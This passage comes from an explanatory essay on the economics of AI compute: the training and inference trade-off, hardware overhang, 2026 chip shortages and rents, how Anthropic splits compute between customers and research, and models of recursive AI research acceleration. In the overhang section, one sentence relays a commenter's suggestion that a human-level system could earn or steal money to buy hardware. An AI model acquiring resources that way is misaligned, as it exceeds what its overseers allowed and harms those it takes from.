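*TasteVal* (2026) applied the idea to a newer model, Opus 5.5, in a test of experimental AI research skill. It compared scores with total spending, counting model fees, chips at $2.50 an hour and human salaries at $119 an hour. Opus 5.5 outperformed the human experts at lower cost on all four tasks compared, and humans did not become the better buy at any budget tested. Four tasks are a small sample, and the humans' scores varied widely, but the result is the opposite of what Ord's figures for o3 suggested.

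Some tests may also understate what longer thinking can achieve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that scores can stop rising because the test limits steps or time, even though the model could have made further progress. Few studies have covered a wide enough range of spending to tell whether scores level off because of the test's limits or the model's.

### Training a better successor

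A developer can also use additional hardware to train a better model. Because one training run serves every copy, the developer can justify spending far more on it than anyone could justify spending on one person's education. Epoch AI notes that companies commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, although each running instance needs only a few dozen.

Training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it needs fewer operations to do the same work. The developer can also use less compute for training and let the weaker model reason for longer or make repeated attempts.

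Epoch AI used this trade-off to estimate the return to expanding both. Let T be the compute used for training and I the compute used for inference. The argument makes two assumptions:

- With the same model, doubling I doubles output.
- Multiplying T by some factor x allows the developer to divide I by x^c and still get the same output.

Together these imply that

output = constant × I × T^c.

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, though with substantial uncertainty. Doubling inference compute alone doubles output. If c is 1, doubling training compute alone also doubles output, and doubling both gives four times the output from twice the compute. If c is only 0.5, doubling both still gives about 2.8 times the output.

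A human economy also gets increasing returns from research, since one discovery can make every worker more productive, but it cannot copy a trained worker. An AI developer can benefit from research and also copy a trained model, which is why Epoch AI expects increasing returns to be stronger for AI.

**How far the increasing returns extend.** Developers can usually trade training against inference only over a range of a few powers of ten, but returns can still increase if they expand both together and keep the ratio within that range. The increasing returns must eventually end, because no amount of training can reduce the computation needed for a task to zero. Epoch AI therefore expects them to last for some number of doublings, which depends on the task.

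The calculation also assumes prices stay the same. With a demand elasticity of e, selling four times as much work multiplies earnings by 4^(1 − 1/e). If e is 2, earnings double, which only matches the increase in hardware. At an elasticity of 1.25, the figure implied by the computer industry's past revenue, earnings rise by 32%. When c is 1, doubling the hardware more than doubles earnings only if e is above 2, or if the better model can do valuable work the old one couldn't.

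Epoch AI also considered an imaginary economy in which AI systems make chips, and all the chips go to training or running AI. If c is 1, the growth rate doubles each time the stock of chips and the compute used for training both double, so growth keeps accelerating. The example leaves out wear on the chips and every other input to making them, so we can't use it to estimate how fast a real economy would grow.

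### When larger models stop paying

Customers may not pay enough for a better model to cover the cost of training it, and a larger model also costs more to run. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, looked for the point at which a developer should stop. In their model, a single seller chooses the number of weights n, the amount of training data d and the number of tokens to sell t. If one dollar buys E operations, then

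training cost = 6nd/E and running cost = 2nt/E.

Quality improves only if the model and its training data grow together, and it grows roughly as the 0.3 power of their size. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, costs 100 times as much to train and ten times as much to run per token. Its quality only about doubles, by a measure Hao and Merrill base on how well the model predicts text. Enlarging the model stops being profitable when the extra revenue from better quality no longer covers the additional training and running costs.

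The profitable size depends on how much more customers will pay for quality, and it grows as hardware and software improve. In the most favourable case that Hao and Merrill consider, the highest price customers will pay rises in direct proportion to quality. In a middle case, each doubling of quality adds the same amount to that price.

Hao and Merrill calculate that, at recent rates of improvement, profitable spending on training could grow at most 7.6-fold a year in the favourable case and 4.1-fold in the middle case. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. They conclude that this growth is profitable only if the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality.

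However, the fivefold figure counts operations, whereas Hao and Merrill's limits are in dollars. A dollar buys about 1.37 times as many operations each year, so spending on training has grown about 3.6-fold a year, which is below both limits. The spending may still be unprofitable, because the limits may be far too high. As their general formula approaches the middle case, it allows growth of only 1.37-fold a year, while their separate formula for that case allows 4.1-fold.

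The conclusion is firmer if hardware stops improving. The limit is then about 4.7-fold a year even in the favourable case, and spending would have to rise fivefold each year for operations to do the same. Training compute could still grow, but continuing at its present rate would reduce profits.

Hao and Merrill assume a monopoly, and competition could change how much training is profitable. They also leave out the possibility that a better model speeds up AI research, which would give developers another reason to train one.

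A shortage of training data would change the decision more sharply. In their model, once a developer has used all the data it can get, a larger AI model is no better. Cheaper chips then lower the cost of the training run but don't make a larger run worthwhile, so the developer should spend less on training as hardware improves.

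## How much hardware is within reach, and at what price

A developer may have profitable uses for a hundred times its present hardware but be unable to get that much. In the first months, its expansion depends on how many suitable chips already exist and what it costs to take them over from their current users. After that, it depends on how fast the world can make chips and find places to run them.

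### Hardware overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when developers finish the software. If the owners can switch this hardware to AI, many such systems will probably appear almost as soon as the first. If the software is instead ready before the hardware has become cheap, powerful systems are expensive at first and remain rare.

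*Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's account of the argument he and Shulman presented in 2010, starts from a forecast by several writers that chips as powerful as a human brain would be cheap by about 2040 and that human-level AI would follow within 30 years. Critics objected that people could have powerful hardware without knowing how to write the software. Shulman and Sandberg partly agreed, noting that hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence.

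If hardware is the obstacle to human-level AI, researchers will get such a system working about as soon as they have a machine able to run it. That machine will be close to the largest they can afford, leaving little computing power for a second copy, so the number of copies will grow only as fast as the available hardware.

If software is the obstacle to building a capable AI system, chips keep improving for years while researchers search for the missing ideas. By the time researchers find those ideas, one copy of the system needs only a small part of the hardware that a project can afford. The project can then run many copies at once, or a faster or larger version.

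The size of the jump depends on the length of the delay. If computer prices halve every two years, as in Hanson's example, a project with a fixed budget can start with

copies = 2^(years of delay ÷ 2),

where the delay runs from the year in which it could first have afforded to run one copy. A delay of 10 years gives 32 copies, and a delay of 20 years gives about 1,000.

People who think the software is easy should therefore expect human-level AI early, with fairly gradual growth afterwards, while people who think it is hard should expect it late, with sudden growth. Sandberg found it hard to see a coherent case for a late, smooth arrival. The same reasoning underlies the claim that a pause in AI development would build up a hardware overhang, because factories would keep producing chips.

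### Training clusters as a source of copies

Shulman and Sandberg compared the hardware a project owns with the hardware needed to run its system. Modern AI models also need hardware for training, and training takes far more than running a single copy. A developer can therefore spend nearly all it can afford on producing its first capable system and still have enough hardware to run a great many copies when training ends.

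The cost formulas that Hao and Merrill use give a rough idea of how many. Training a model with n weights on d tokens takes 6nd operations, and generating one token takes 2n. If the cluster (a group of chips working as one machine) then runs the model for as long as it spent training it, it can generate

6nd ÷ 2n = 3d tokens.

In the time it takes to train a model, the training cluster could instead use that model to generate three times as many tokens as it trained on, whatever the model's size. Suppose training took 100 days and used 10 trillion tokens. The cluster could then generate 300 billion tokens a day. If a day of human thought is equivalent to 240,000 tokens, this matches the thinking of 1.25 million people.

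In practice the number is lower, because chips running a model spend much of their time reading weights from memory. If they do a quarter as much useful arithmetic as in training, the cluster does the work of about 310,000 people. If the first system of its kind also needs 100 times as many tokens as a person for the same work, the cluster does the work of 3,100 people, which would still be a large research staff.

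xAI built Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s in Memphis, to train its Grok 3 model. Epoch AI's central estimate is that OpenAI's 480,000 chips could run 7 million digital workers. At that ratio, a cluster the size of Colossus could run about 1.5 million, though both figures have a very wide margin of error.

### Could a project simply buy more?

Bostrom thought a project might expand by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he expected a surge in demand from AI to raise chip prices, which would lead manufacturers to increase capacity quickly.

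Katja Grace, who wrote the guide, doubted that such an easy gain would still be available. Hardware can replace good software to some extent, so if it is also cheap, a project would have bought a lot of it well before its system reached human level. Bostrom similarly suggested that a human-level system might gain knowledge very quickly by reading the internet, and Grace replied that its developers would already have had weaker versions read it. Grace added that using up an overhang is a one-time gain, so it cannot sustain rapid growth.

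A commenter on the guide suggested that the ability to use a resource might jump at some threshold. For example, systems below human level might not really be able to read, so the internet would be useless to them until they suddenly could. But the commenter recognized that anyone who argues this way must still explain why the ability jumps, and that the existence of unused resources doesn't explain it.

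The commenter also pointed out that a human-level system could earn or steal money to buy hardware its developers could not previously afford. This would matter most to a handful of people in a basement, since a large government project would already have the money.

Ordinary commercial use could also create a threshold. Suppose a coding agent finishes 40% of its jobs correctly, and checking its work takes as long as doing the job by hand. Nobody would pay for it. At 90%, a customer might skip most of the checks and hand over a whole category of work. Demand for copies could therefore rise abruptly even if the agent's ability improved smoothly.

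Something like this seems to have happened in early 2026, when businesses began to use agents widely. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion about a quarter later. There was no idle stock of chips to meet this demand, and by March customers could hardly rent any of Nvidia's main AI chips, whatever the length of the rental.

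Grace was therefore right that developers would not leave useful hardware untouched. But chips already in use can still be part of an overhang, because they can be moved from less valuable work to a better AI system. SemiAnalysis names image and video generation as a major source of demand in early 2026. If an AI engineer earned 15 times the rent of its chip, whoever ran it could easily outbid most people renting chips for such uses.

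### Why developers still run short

Owners of training clusters report more demand than they can serve, even though the clusters can run so many copies of an AI system. One reason is that a developer usually wants the cluster for its next training run as soon as the last one ends. Elon Musk's SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026 and rents many of its chips to other AI companies. Yet in December, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Musk publicly asked other providers for chips to run Grok for its users. With those chips, SpaceX could use all the unrented part of its newer cluster, Colossus 2, for training.

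Google has also run short of computing capacity, although it planned $180 billion to $190 billion of capital investment in 2026. Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* describes a lease of about 110,000 Nvidia chips, which Google said it needed as "bridge capacity" because business demand for its agents was even higher than expected. According to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*, the chips are in a data centre that Musk's company built for Grok.

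This is the kind of diversion an overhang requires. Hardware that one developer gathered for its own model can serve another developer's customers a few months after the two developers sign a contract, without new construction. It also shows that the stock is limited, since even Google had to get chips from a competitor.

Demand for hardware has grown partly because each chip brings in more revenue. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and its compute about threefold, so its revenue per unit of compute has roughly tripled each year. Some of the increase comes from higher profit margins, and some probably from a larger share of chips serving customers. A developer will report a shortage, however many chips it has, as long as one more chip would bring in much more than it costs to rent.

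### How fast the supply grows

Outbidding other users gives one developer a larger share of the world's chips without adding to the total. A developer that already uses a tenth of them can increase its supply at most tenfold this way. The combined supply of all developers can grow only as fast as factories make new chips and developers divert existing ones from other uses.

The compute of the leading AI companies has grown about threefold a year. This is roughly the product of three factors:

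3 = 1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8.

The 1.4 comes from better chips, which perform more operations for the same area of silicon. The 1.2 comes from new factories. Building them faster will be hard until at least 2030, because they need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and are in short supply.

The 1.8 comes from diverting wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, from other devices to AI. This source will soon run out. By the end of 2027, AI is set to take 86% of the wafers made with N3, an advanced process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, up from 60%. Taking all the remaining N3 wafers would then give AI a one-time increase of only 16% in its supply from that process.

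Without diversion, growth falls to 1.4 × 1.2, or about 1.7-fold a year, and the doubling time lengthens from less than 8 months to about 16. To see what this does to an expansion, take the points at which competing sellers stopped buying in the engineer-on-a-chip example. If compute grows g-fold each year, reaching n times the starting quantity takes

years = ln n ÷ ln g.

| Demand elasticity | Expansion worth making | Years at threefold growth | Years at 1.7-fold growth |
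|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 times | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 15 times | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 225 times | 4.9 | 10.4 |

Better software would shorten these times. If the number of chips needed per copy halved every year, the number of copies could grow about 3.4-fold a year even after diversion ended, and a 225-fold expansion would take four and a half years. An expansion that relied only on new chips would take much longer, although every developer would profit from expanding immediately.

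Predictions of scarcity have often been wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a set of commodities would become more expensive in the decade up to 1990. Ehrlich lost, although he would have won in some other decades. High prices encourage people to produce more of a material or replace it with another. Advanced chips have fewer substitutes than most metals, and their makers can't increase output as easily, so a chip shortage could last longer.

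In early 2026, higher prices at first reduced the available computing capacity, which is a small piece of evidence against Bostrom's expectation that they would quickly increase it. SemiAnalysis reports that the contract prices of two common types of memory chip were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier. Companies that assemble AI servers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of parts. Some data-centre operators no longer expected a good enough return, so they delayed or abandoned their plans, which took still more chips off the rental market.

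In such a market, expanding costs a large buyer more than the price of the added chips. If the buyer faces a supply elasticity of 0.2 over the next six months, the marginal cost of a chip under the earlier formula is six times its price, unless the buyer has fixed the price of its other chips by contract.

### Rents in 2026

Chip rents rose between late 2025 and early 2026, even for Nvidia's older Hopper generation, the H100 and H200. From surveys of more than 100 buyers and sellers, SemiAnalysis found that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected the rents of older chips to fall, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) does the same work more cheaply.

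This was a large rise from a low base. According to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a comparable contract cost between $2.70 and $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023.

Prices also understated the shortage. SemiAnalysis' general index of H100 rents stayed close to $2.80 from November to March, even though chips for rent without a contract had sold out by February. Providers seldom change the posted prices of such chips, so customers first notice a shortage when they find none available. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 Hopper chips, half had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

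Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a similar case in China. In September, a customer was willing to pay up to 100,000 yuan a month for each H100 server on a three-month rental, 15% above the highest rent in the publication's index, but still found no supplier.

GPU rents kept rising through summer and into autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites Ornn data showing increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

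These increases weaken one reason to delay a purchase, which is that computers usually get cheaper. A buyer who waited through 2026 for older chips to become cheap would have paid more to rent hardware in the meantime.

Accurate reports of the rental price of the same chip can differ considerably, depending on whether they use completed rentals or advertised rates. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared the two for the H100 in mid-October. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, nearly 30% higher.

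The assumed rental price affects how much expansion is worthwhile. At $2.74 an hour, an H100 costs about $24,000 a year, so an AI engineer earning $250,000 a year would bring in about ten times its rent instead of 15 times. With a demand elasticity of 2, competing sellers would then stop expanding at about 110 times the starting quantity instead of 225 times.

**Large leases.** The largest AI companies pay for more than the chip itself. They need many chips with fast connections between them, and enough security to protect their model weights and customers' data. From October 2026, Google's lease from SpaceX costs $920 million a month, which comes to about $11.50 per chip-hour:

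$920 million ÷ (110,000 chips × 730 hours) ≈ $11.50.

The leased chips are a mix of GB200s and GB300s. When Google signed, its price was roughly twice the spot price, so it was paying something like $460 million a month extra for a large, secure block of chips available soon.

Anthropic got a much lower rate. Fortune (2026) reports that in May the company agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or around $5.30 per chip-hour. Much of the difference is likely due to the many older chips in Anthropic's lease.

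By late November the market looked weaker. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, cites a SemiAnalysis report that SpaceX had cut the rent of smaller Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12. Anthropic had also reportedly declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering these for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, compared with Ornn's transaction price of $6.53.

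SemiAnalysis also found that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell by 10% in November, the first monthly fall it had seen for many types of contract. Musk replied, according to IBTimes UK, that rents were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and that large, well-connected blocks were becoming much more expensive. He gave no figures, and he has an interest in making this claim because he rents out such blocks. SpaceX planned to install more chips in 2027, which gave it a reason to fill its existing clusters quickly.

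One month of lower prices is too little to show that the shortage is over, and Anthropic was not cutting back overall. Sen reports that Anthropic had committed up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX's computing capacity through 2029, and that its payments were due to reach $3.1 billion a month, about two and a half times the amount agreed in May. The old H200s may have become poor value next to newer chips.

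**Restricted markets.** Prices in China, where American export controls bar Blackwell chips, give some idea of how much more buyers would pay if chips were even scarcer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a B300 rack that sells for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly fetched $2.8 million there in October 2026. Part of that price pays smugglers for their risk, but the buyer evidently expected the hardware to be worth nearly five times its normal price. This fits Shulman's view that chip prices could rise far above current levels.

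### Waiting for chips, buildings and power

Even a developer with unlimited money has to wait, and the wait grows with the size of the expansion. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to get past the main obstacle at each level of spending on compute:

| Main obstacle | Developer's investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
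| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year, although Epoch AI thought it might add as little as four months. The estimate in the first row had become too optimistic by the spring of 2026, when someone looking for newly installed Blackwell chips had to wait until at least June or July.

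These waits help to settle the dispute between Bostrom and Grace. A small project with $300,000 of compute could normally grow a hundredfold almost immediately through rental alone, much as Bostrom imagined. A project that already uses $3 billion of compute would need $300 billion for the same growth, which could mean waiting for new chip factories. Since the leading AI companies already spend billions, the developers most likely to build the first very capable system are the least able to expand quickly by buying more compute. A small group that obtained or copied such a system could multiply its hardware much faster, though it would start with far less.

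Chips, buildings and power also have to be ready together, because chips can't be used without the other two. S&P Global Energy reports an estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the AI servers that manufacturers are expected to ship. By SemiAnalysis' figures, a 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 GB300s, so 60 gigawatts would power about 29 million.

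When Musk asked for chips to run Grok, he wanted only GB300s that were already online. Google's lease with SpaceX let Google cancel, or accept fewer chips for a lower fee, if SpaceX failed to deliver all the chips by the end of September.

Companies can sometimes build data centres much faster than usual. xAI completed Colossus in 122 days, compared with one to two years for a typical one of that size. But Colossus needed only about 300 megawatts, while Meta's Hyperion, planned at more than 1,500 megawatts, was expected to take four to five years.

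Models that leave out construction delays can greatly overstate how fast developers will expand. GATE implied that the best policy in 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI, which built GATE, called this result dubious, partly because investors don't know what returns to expect. It also noted that GATE does not represent construction times in much detail.

Epoch AI expected the delays to slow the growth of compute soon. At its 2025 growth rate, OpenAI's stock of compute would have been worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI thought longer delays would postpone this to about 2035.

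The slowdown had not clearly appeared by late 2026. OpenAI's spending on compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the forecast. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, 2.2-fold growth in spending gives threefold growth in compute, the rate the leading companies have maintained. However, much of the growth in 2026 came from diverting wafers, which can continue for only another year or two.

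Capable AI systems might eventually shorten the time it takes to build data centres, by improving their design or controlling construction robots. Epoch AI considered this possible but very speculative. A system that could do only software work would still need people to build the data centres and connect them to power.

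## Dividing hardware between customers and research

A developer that has to wait months for new chips must decide how to use the ones it has. It can use most of them either to serve paying customers or to develop its next system, and more chip time for one leaves less for the other.

### The equal-return rule

The developer gets the most from a fixed stock of chips when the last chip in each use adds the same value. Suppose one more research chip would add $16 an hour and one more chip for customers would add $10. Moving a chip from customers to research then gains $6. As more chips move, the return to research falls and the return from customers rises, until moving another chip gains nothing. A developer that can also buy chips should continue until

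value of the last chip serving customers = value of the last research chip = cost of a chip.

A research chip is worth the later profit from better models, discounted for the delay and the chance that the research fails. None of that profit appears in this year's revenue, so an estimate based on revenue alone understates how many chips the developer wants.

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips to serve customers and another 10,000 for research. The last chip serving customers earns $12 an hour, and the last research chip adds later profit worth $9 an hour. Each return is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of chips in that use, as it would be with a demand elasticity of 2. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, the developer gains by adding chips to each use until the last one returns $3 an hour. Customers alone would justify 160,000 chips and research another 90,000, so the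 developer wants 250,000 in total.

If the developer can get only 100,000 chips, it should give 64,000 to customers and 36,000 to research. At that split, the last chip in each use adds $4.74 an hour. If all 100,000 served customers, the last would earn $3.79. Research therefore raises the value of an additional chip. It also leads the developer to turn away customers who would pay $4 an hour for hardware that rents for $3.

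### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's IPO filing shows this choice in unusual detail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* dates the filing to 26 October 2026 and gives revenue of $16.286 billion and compute costs of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the filing to work out where the compute went. The last two rows are its own estimates.

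| Billions of dollars | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Total spending on compute | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Compute for paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Compute for free users (upper limit) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Compute for research, training and internal use (lower limit) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

At least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to research, training and internal use of its models, up from about 52% a year earlier. The share that served customers fell from 44% to 27%. Revenue per dollar of compute still rose about fivefold between early 2025 and mid-2026, so the increase did not come from giving customers a larger share of the hardware.

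Each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in an average of about $6.80 of revenue, or $5.50 after marketing and payments to sales partners. The last dollar probably brought in less, but Anthropic reports in the filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. If Anthropic follows the equal-return rule, it must expect the last dollar of research compute to be worth at least as much as the sales it gives up.

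Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split of hardware between customers and research. The commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A developer with that belief would value research chips highly even if better models did little for next year's sales.

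The returns may also be unequal because a developer can't move every chip between customers and research. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how many customers it will have. Cloud companies also run its models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may be unable to reassign that hardware to research. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*, almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the clouds of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft.

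Anthropic would have limited room to expand research by taking compute from customers, even if it could move all of it. Moving all the compute that served paying and free users to research would have raised research compute by about half and ended Anthropic's revenue. Moving half the research compute to customers would have more than doubled the capacity for serving them.

**Inside the research budget.** In 2024, when experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research compute, running AI systems as researchers hardly counted.

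OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so the share must have been 1% or less at the start. Anthropic examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That is about six for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. In one week of July, 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work.

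### When copies have to wait for experiments

AI research uses human researchers, copies of the AI system, and compute for experiments. Both people and copies can propose a change to a training method and write the code for it. Testing the change usually requires training a model with it, which takes chips no matter how good the idea is.

Imagine a research cluster of 1,000 chips. Each copy of the AI system runs on one chip and designs one experiment a day, and each experiment takes nine chips for a day. The best division is 100 copies and 900 chips for experiments, which gives 100 results a day. Suppose better software then lets each copy design ten experiments a day. The developer needs only about 11 copies and moves the other 89 chips to experiments. The cluster then produces about 110 results a day, so making each copy ten times as productive raises research output by only 10%.

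In this example nothing can replace an experiment. Economists describe less rigid cases with the elasticity of substitution, which measured how poorly AI could replace human effort in software development. If labour (human and AI) and experiments contribute equally at the start, the standard formula is

research = (½ × experiments^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and both inputs start at 1. With experimental compute held fixed, more labour has these effects:

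| Elasticity of substitution | Research with 10 times the labour | Research with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental hardware is low, almost every extra chip is soon best used for experiments. If it is above 1, a developer could keep increasing research output by running more copies of the AI system, even with a fixed amount of experimental hardware. The two cases differ only modestly when labour has grown tenfold but enormously after further growth, so the elasticity is hard to estimate from past data.

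Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how readily labour and compute can replace each other. They used data on how AI companies' use of the two responded to changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes that the estimates range from fixed proportions, as in the example of the 1,000 chips, to inputs that readily replace each other.

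How much hardware research needs depends largely on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Researchers can make progress with modest hardware if trials on small models reliably predict results in large ones. If they must test ideas near the size of the newest model, experiments need more computing power with each generation, and extra labour can't make up for a lack of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure the elasticity directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This trial would be cheaper with AI labour than with human researchers. It would cost even less to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both, but their answers would only be opinions.

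Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues that a shortage of experimental compute would probably slow AI research later and less than such formulas suggest. Better researchers learn more from each experiment because they choose more informative ones and stop failing runs early. They can also work on improvements that need few large trials, such as better tools for agents. Estimates of substitution from ordinary industries are based on small changes in labour, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a millionfold increase.

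Davidson also points out that better algorithms reduce the number of chips each experiment needs. In the example of the 1,000 chips, if the copies become ten times as productive and each experiment needs half as many chips, the cluster produces about 217 results a day instead of 110. Research on efficient training therefore eases the hardware limit on all other research.

However, there is evidence that some improvements help only large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and others that algorithms for the main stage of training became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale. A developer with a fixed stock of chips might discover good methods but be unable to train a model large enough to benefit from them. But researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to keep getting more hardware.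 With fixed hardware, they would have a reason to look for methods that don't need larger models.

### How strong the research loop is now

A better model helps researchers to find better algorithms, which help them to train a better model. Whether this loop gathers speed by itself depends on how much is lost on each turn. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as

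return to research × research gain per point of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1.

They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate from past models that each 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so the last factor is 6.5.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so the return is about 1. The condition becomes

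1 × gain per point × 6.5 > 1,

and each extra point of capability must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly, this is

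4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% per point. To meet the 15% threshold, staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive over those 16 points. The fourfold figure is probably too high as well, since people tend to overrate such gains and their labour is only one part of research. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it was getting stronger.

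The threshold is sensitive to how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3.5-fold to tenfold a year for the whole process of making a model. At tenfold, with research effort still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would be only 7%, below the 9% estimate.

Their model also supports a more sceptical reading, based on what developers spend. The equal-return rule applies within a research budget too, so the last dollar spent on copies should add as much research as the last dollar spent on experiments or salaries. If it does, an input's share of the budget equals the elasticity of research with respect to that input. When copies take 5% of the budget, 10% more copies add about 0.5% more research.

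Improving a model has much the same effect as running more copies of it. Older data on how developers can trade training against inference imply that one point of capability is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies. That would raise research by 15% only if copies made up at least half the research budget. No company has published this share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase shows how fast the share can rise, but the increase began from such a low level that copies may still cost much less than experiments or staff.

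### What a self-sustaining acceleration would require

Cunningham and colleagues measured the loop at one point in time. Tadepalli asked whether a software intelligence explosion would eventually occur if recent trends continued with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff.

Tadepalli's model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research that a chip produces on those tasks. Tadepalli rejects the benchmark model's assumption that enough copies of a weak researcher equal a brilliant one, arguing that no number of first-year students could match the person who led the work on the first GPT models.

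If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster while people remain slow at the rest, and the human tasks come to set the pace. If only capability improves, the developer must spread the same chips over more and more tasks, with no more AI labour in total. An explosion therefore needs both returns to exceed 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research inputs

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research inputs).

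Here, σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Tadepalli set it at 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model.

Tadepalli combined several estimates and concluded that the efficiency of AI on a fixed task has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The efficiency return is the ratio of the logarithms of these rates, 0.92 to 0.86, which is 1.07. Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace of progress.

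Tadepalli measured capability with METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli attributed 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to more compute, and obtained a capability return of 3.45.

The inputs to both figures are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only the efficiency return was too low in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

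Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover noisy historical data. A firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The growth rate of efficiency also mattered more than all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

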